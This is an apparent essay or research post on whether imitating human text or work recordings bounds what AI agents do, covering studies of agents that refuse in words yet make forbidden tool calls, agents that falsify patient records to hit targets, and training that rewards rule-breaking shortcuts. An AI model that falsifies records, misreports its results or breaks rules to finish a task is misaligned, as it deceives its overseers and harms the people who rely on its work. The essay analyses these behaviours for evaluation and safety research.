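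Tool calls avoid part of the problem, because an agent either sends an email or doesn't, and the log records which. But safety scores based on tool calls can still mislead. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study, the share of harmful requests that led to no forbidden tool call ranged from 21% to 80% across six models under neutral instructions. Among runs in which a model used any tool, the range was 11% to 24%. Most of the apparent difference in safety came from how readily the models used tools. Changing the instructions also moved individual models' scores by 21 to 57 percentage points.

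Mahajan's result is a good reason to distrust any single figure for the gap between what a model says and what it chooses. But it doesn't explain away the altered patient records, because those agents could have stopped and reported that they had missed the target.

### Did the gap come from human text?

If models had learned from people to say one thing and do another, we would expect the gap to run in the same direction as it does in people and to appear in base models, before any post-training.

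In the human studies that Bo and colleagues adapted, people said they trusted algorithms less than human experts, and they also avoided betting on algorithms they had seen make mistakes. Like people, the models rated algorithms as less trustworthy, but they bet on them. They may well have picked up the stated distrust from human writing, but they can't have copied the gap between ratings and bets from people, who showed distrust in both.

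The base models that Xu and colleagues tested were also inconsistent. But these models gave nearly equal probabilities to both options in both kinds of question, so their answers were nearly random. The researchers attributed this to a lack of strong beliefs, which is different from hypocrisy.

Their conclusion that post-training makes the inconsistency worse depends on the measure. They compared five base models with their post-trained versions, and in three pairs the post-trained version's answers matched more often. The gap widened in all five pairs only on a score that compares probabilities, and a model that is undecided about everything looks almost perfectly consistent on that score.

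Post-training is a more convincing explanation for the agents that refuse in words and act anyway, since human writing probably contains few examples of people typing "I can't do that" while doing it. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that developers have mostly rewarded refusals in text, and that this training does not fully carry over to tool calls. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, likewise trace the problem to developers training agents to refuse unsafe requests, a method made for chatbots. This explanation remains a hypothesis, but it fits the pattern well.

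The falsified records are harder to explain. People manipulate figures to meet targets, and Li and colleagues point out that models may learn deception from human data. But the models could equally have learned it from later training that rewarded finished tasks. Their reluctance to take on questions with unwelcome answers could also come from either human data or later training, since people avoid awkward truths and developers train models to please.

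To separate these causes, researchers would need to give the same task to a base model, its post-trained version and a group of people. That is difficult because base models follow instructions poorly and often fail to write a usable tool call. For now, there is clear evidence that models' actions differ from their words, but little evidence that they inherited this gap from people.

### Training on what succeeds

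Developers commonly train agents on results, for example by rewarding a model whenever the program it was asked to fix runs, whether or not a person would have taken the same steps. Even a model that had copied human conduct perfectly would not keep to it after such training.

The imitation bound can disappear quickly, even in a simple version of this training. Suppose that in the office task, the model initially opens the finance folder in one attempt in 1,000, the same rate as in the human writing it learned from. Developers run the task many times, keep only the attempts in which the report arrived by five, and train the model to imitate those. Attempts that open the folder always succeed, while attempts that respect the rule succeed only when the deputy manager answers, which is half the time.

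Each round of training then doubles the odds that the model opens the folder. More generally, if it starts with probability *q* of taking a shortcut, and the success rates are *s* for the shortcut and *h* for the honest route, the odds after *n* rounds are

(*q* / (1 − *q*)) × (*s* / *h*)*ⁿ*.

With these numbers, the model opens the folder in 51% of attempts after ten rounds and 97% after fifteen. In every round, the model imitated its own successes rather than people. Real reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities differently, but it also tends to favour whatever scored well.

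The same training process removes the shortcut if the developers also check the log and reject every attempt that opened the folder. But they can do this only for violations that they think of and can detect. An agent that reuses last quarter's approval may pass the check, and training would then favour reusing approvals instead.

Developers can also penalise the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities, but this helps less than one might expect. On the −log scale used for training, making a one-in-1,000 act certain counts as a change of about 6.9, the same as making ten fifty-fifty word choices certain. A penalty loose enough to let the model improve its style may therefore also let it break the rule. Cohen and colleagues raised a related worry in 2024 about rare actions that an imitator can't rule out.

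Cohen and Hutter's reassurance covers only imitation learners, so the more an agent's training after imitation changed its behaviour, the less the reassurance applies. Li and colleagues' scenarios don't measure that change, because they apply pressure through the agent's instructions and leave its training unchanged. Several developers reported unauthorised actions by their agents in 2026, but those agents had all undergone extensive post-training, so the incidents are not evidence about the effects of imitating text alone.

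### What an evaluator should measure

An evaluator who wants to know what an agent does should start with the log it produces as it works, which is far more complete than any record an employer has of its staff's behaviour. The log should include actions that a security system blocked. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, blocking forbidden calls kept sensitive data out of the agents' answers but did not detectably reduce how often the agents attempted those calls. Anyone who counted only completed violations would have thought the agents had improved.

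Evaluators should score refusals in chat separately from restraint in tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that the two are only partly linked and that the link differs between models, so one can't be used to measure the other. Evaluators should also report how often an agent uses tools at all and how well it handles legitimate requests. Otherwise an agent that hardly ever acts will look safer than one that acts often and carefully.

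The tasks should look like ordinary work. In *PropensityBench* (2025), the safe tool keeps returning errors while a harmful one works, so the agent has to persist, give up or break the rules. The agent whose finance manager is on leave is in a similar position. Mahajan's results suggest that such tests should also let the agent ask somebody or report that it can't finish, and should count those outcomes separately. Each task also needs several settings, because the same models treated a journal and a grant application so differently.

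Small risks add up over many decisions. If an agent breaks a rule in one decision in 1,000, and its decisions are independent, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of breaking a rule at least once in 1,000 decisions, which a busy agent might make in a day. Short tests can't rule out rates this low. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs, but Li and colleagues calculate that its true failure rate across scenarios like theirs could still be as high as 8.8%. To be reasonably sure that a rate is below one in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 decisions without a violation.

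None of this tests the imitation bound, which compares an agent's conduct with people's. To test it, an evaluator has to give the same files, rule and deadline to human staff who don't know that their violations are being counted. Without the human violation rate, we can't tell whether an agent's rate of 25% is better or worse than the average office's.

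## Would recordings of people's actions give a better limit?

An evaluator would have to record staff at work to find out how often they break rules. Developers could also train a model on those recordings, so that it imitates what people do instead of what they write about it. Centaur, the model trained on key presses from psychology experiments, is a small-scale example. Several companies and laboratories are collecting recordings of longer and more ordinary tasks.

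### What developers have recorded

Roboticists often collect recordings by steering robots through tasks, a method called teleoperation. In ALOHA, a system that Tony Zhao and colleagues described in 2023, the operator moves one pair of robot arms by hand and a second pair copies the movement. A network trained on about ten minutes of demonstrations learned tasks such as slotting in a battery, with a success rate of 80% to 90%. For the DROID dataset (2024), 50 people spent a year collecting 76,000 demonstrations that totaled only about 350 hours, which shows why data on physical action are so scarce.

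Computer use is much easier to record. For *Video PreTraining* (2022), OpenAI researchers paid contractors to play Minecraft and recorded every key press and mouse movement along with the picture on the screen. About 2,000 hours of play was enough to train a program to infer from video which keys the player had pressed. The researchers ran this program on 70,000 hours of online video and used the results to train a second program to imitate the players. *OpenCUA* (2025) describes a similar collection for ordinary software, with about 22,600 recorded tasks across more than 200 applications and websites.

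In April 2026, Meta told employees in the United States that it was installing software to capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with occasional snapshots of the screen for context, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). According to a memo, Meta's models still performed poorly with features such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and staff could help "simply by doing their daily work".

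OpenAI has collected the products of work. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, cites reports that it asked contractors for real spreadsheets and presentations from previous jobs. *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, an Outlook Business article relaying a report by Wired, adds that contractors had to pair each file with the original request, such as a manager's instruction. The OpenAI document quoted in the article is about measuring how well models perform such tasks, despite the headline's reference to training. A request and a finished file also leave out everything the worker did in between, which Meta's software was meant to capture.

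### A deed with its situation attached

Recordings avoid most of the distortion that written accounts introduce. If cameras had filmed the people who found wallets in the earlier example, a perfect imitator of the recordings would return 60% of wallets, as those people did, instead of the 96% in their written accounts. Recordings would also show the difference between the two towns whose written accounts were identical.

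Recordings also show the imitator the situation in which each person acted. A snapshot taken just before a click shows what the employee was looking at, and the time between clicks shows how long she waited. Recordings therefore cover small decisions that people don't write about, such as when to stop waiting for the deputy manager and try something else. If the imitator also outputs clicks and keystrokes, a limit on its outputs directly limits what it does, as with Christiano's copycat.

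### Behaving for the recorder

People may behave differently when they know someone is recording them. Psychologists call this the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where engineers began changing the lighting in 1924. Steven Levitt and John List found the original lighting data and reanalysed them in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2011). They saw weak signs of a subtle effect, but not the dramatic pattern in the popular story, in which output rose whether the lights became brighter or dimmer because the workers responded to the attention.

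The effect does seem to exist. In 2014, Jim McCambridge and colleagues reviewed 19 studies designed to measure it and concluded that taking part in research can change people's behaviour, but that we know little about when this happens, why, or by how much.

Some individual studies have found that being watched has large effects. Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues (2014) put electronic counters on the soap and gel dispensers in a Canadian hospital and found that staff used the dispensers roughly three times as often when a hygiene auditor was in sight. Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell, mainly because existing staff changed their behaviour. The evidence that weaker reminders of being watched have an effect is poorer. In a 2006 study, people put nearly three times as much money in a coffee room's honesty box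 when a picture of eyes hung above it, but two meta-analyses in 2017 found that such pictures do not make people more generous.

Unlike a picture of eyes, an auditor or a theft detector can get someone into trouble. Meta told staff that it would use the recordings only to train models, not to assess performance. Staff who believed this may have changed their behaviour less, but the company was also planning large layoffs at the time.

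Recordings may still be useful even if people behave better while being recorded. Suppose staff open the finance folder without approval on 5% of ordinary occasions, but on only 1% when software is recording them. An agent that imitated the recordings faithfully would open it without approval 1% of the time, a stricter limit than ordinary conduct would give. But nobody would know the 5% figure, so an evaluator who took the recordings for normal office behaviour would hold other agents to a stricter standard than staff usually meet. Careful staff may also improvise less while being recorded, and improvisation is one of the main things an agent could learn from recordings.

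People paid to demonstrate a task may not do it themselves. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI has dismissed several contractors who help improve its models because they used AI to do the work. A model trained on such work would partly be imitating another model.

### What people will not let a company record

Meta's employees could not opt out of the recording at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against it. They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and that the resulting models might replace them, according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider and the BBC.

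In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions, according to Paul's *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (2026). Later that month, an engineer discovered that employees across the company could open the data, which reportedly included private conversations. Meta switched the programme off within hours. According to NDTV, Meta called this a suspension and said the programme would be optional if it returned. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) still listed it as suspended in mid-September.

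It isn't clear what Meta gained from the recordings. A manager reportedly said in July that they had not been used to train the company's latest models, while Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, said the recordings had been more useful than expected. Meta has not explained how it used them.

Letting employees pause the recording protects them, but it also brings back reporting bias. Staff will pause it before they open a medical letter or complain about a manager, so the recordings will contain many examples of people using dropdown menus and very few of people handling private information. OpenAI's contractors had to remove confidential details from their files, which creates a similar gap. A model trained to imitate the people in either collection would have few examples of discretion to learn from.

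Consent is also a problem, because a recording of an employee's screen captures messages from other people, such as clients, who have not agreed to have them used to train a model. According to TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents*, American employers generally only have to tell staff about such monitoring, while European rules restrict it much more tightly. Recordings may therefore come mostly from places with weak protection, and from people who can't easily refuse.

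### The act without the reason

A camera would show which of the three clerks read the private file, even though they all sent identical emails about it. But it could not show which of the other two had been tempted to read it, because resisting a temptation looks the same on film as not having one.

An imitator can also learn the wrong lesson when a recording leaves out the reasons for an action. Suppose an employee telephones the finance manager, gets her approval and then opens the restricted folder. Software that records only the screen will show a request for a report and then the employee opening the folder. A model trained on enough such recordings will learn to open the folder whenever someone wants a report, without first getting the approval that made the employee's action acceptable.

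More information doesn't always help an imitator. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2019) shows this with the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained to imitate the driver can predict braking very well from the light and ignore a pedestrian in the road. When the model drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may never brake.

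Developers could ask people to explain each action, but an explanation is another written account. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason. *OpenCUA* used a language model to write the reasoning behind each recorded action, which gives the imitator a plausible explanation that may not be the person's own.

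### One slip leads to another

An imitator with an independent 1% chance of a slip at each step has a 63% chance of at least one slip in a 100-step task. A slip matters more when it leads to a situation that no recording covers. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of her driving rarely show how to get back from the edge. An imitator that drifts towards the edge has little to copy and may drift further.

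Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a task has *T* steps, each wrong step costs at most 1, and the imitator errs with probability ε in the situations that people get into. In the worst case, the first error leaves it lost for the rest of the task, which costs up to *T*. It has *T* chances to make that first error, so

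extra cost ≤ *T*²ε.

If ε is one in 1,000 and the task has 100 steps, the imitator could take up to ten wrong steps on average. If it could recover at once from every error, the bound would be 0.1. Without such recovery, an ε of 1% gives a bound of 100 wrong steps out of 100, which guarantees nothing.

A year later, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The imitator acts, a person labels the situations it reached with the correct action, and developers add the labelled situations to the training data. If people can recover from errors easily, the extra error then grows roughly in line with *T* instead of its square. But someone who labels a situation afterwards is stating what she would do, so the gap between what people say and what they do can return. She avoids this if she takes over the controls and acts. Meta may have had something similar in mind. Bosworth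 wrote that the company's agents should "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene", according to iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*, though he did not explain how the training would work.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain imitation can do much better than the *T*² bound suggests. The analysis uses the same −log *q* penalty that trains language models. The probability of a run of actions is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the penalties for the steps add up to the penalty for the whole run, and training pushes the imitator to match complete runs. Longer tasks also supply more steps to learn from, so the error per step shrinks when the same rule of behaviour applies throughout.

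In a simple case, the imitator has to choose among *N* possible rules of behaviour, one of which is the rule that people actually follow. After it has seen *n* complete recordings, the chance that it does something during a run that people never do is at most roughly

log *N* / *n*,

leaving out a small constant. With a million possible rules and 10,000 recordings, that is about 0.14%, however many steps the task has. This is good news for the imitation bound, because it means that small errors need not add up over a long task.

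The guarantee has conditions that office recordings may not meet. The imitator must be able to represent the rule people follow, and the recordings must include whatever people based their actions on, so the guarantee fails if they acted on the unrecorded phone call. It also covers only the kind of task in the recordings. Robots present a further problem because their movements vary continuously, so a copy is never exact. Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie showed in 2025 that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the demonstrator is smooth and skilful and the system is stable.

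### People as they are, or as they say they should be

Even if a developer could solve all these problems and copy real conduct exactly, it is not obvious that anyone should want this. The nurses in Westbrook's study missed at least one required step for 74% of doses, and an exact copy would do the same. People also vary, so one nurse may catch what another misses. A million copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, and a habit that a hospital can tolerate in one person could do far more harm if every copy had it.

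There is still a good case for imitating what people do. People use skill and improvisation that written procedures leave out, and some of the missed steps may have been sensible responses to a busy ward. A machine that followed every written rule exactly would slow work down, as employees do when they work to rule in a dispute. We also know roughly what human failings lead to, and have built audits, insurance and courts to deal with them.

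The case for imitating stated ideals is that they describe how people want others to behave. Most of us would prefer the robot that returns 96% of wallets to the one that returns 60%. Ideals are also plentiful in text, and collecting them requires no surveillance. In a way, developers already train on them, as in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), where a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles.

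But people's stated standards are not always better than their conduct, as LaPiere's hotel owners showed. Ideals also give little guidance on small decisions, and rules often omit exceptions that everybody understands. An agent that fully met these standards might do things that people almost never do, such as reporting every colleague who ticks the box for a check they skipped. Its behavior would then fall outside recorded human conduct, where the imitation bound offers no reassurance.

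A developer could instead use recordings only to predict people. A delivery robot has to expect cyclists to ride through red lights, but it can still obey the lights itself. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) goes further, proposing that machines use human behaviour as evidence of what people want, then help them get it. A machine that watched someone repeatedly fail to give up smoking would ideally help her stop.

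It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a smoker wants to stop. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that any record of behaviour fits many combinations of what a person wants and how well she pursues it. The smoker may want to smoke and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want to stop and be bad at stopping. Her own words would help show which is true, even though they are a poor guide to what she will do.

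Using recordings only for prediction also removes the imitation bound. The machine's goals and any argument that it is safe must then come from somewhere else. A system that predicts people accurately could also use those predictions to manipulate them.

For agents that do office work, a compromise looks more promising to me than any of the three. Developers could record people, discard every run that breaks an important rule, and train on the rest. If a share *c* of the runs survives, each remaining kind of run becomes at most 1/*c* times as common as it was among people. With the nurses, 26% of doses involved no missed step, so the factor would be a little under four. Anything people never do would still be absent from the data. By contrast, repeatedly training an agent on its own successes, as described earlier, can make a rare shortcut almost certain.

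Filtering removes only the violations someone can detect, and it may also discard sensible improvisation. When everyone breaks the rule, filtering leaves nothing to copy, so the agent would have to stop and ask.
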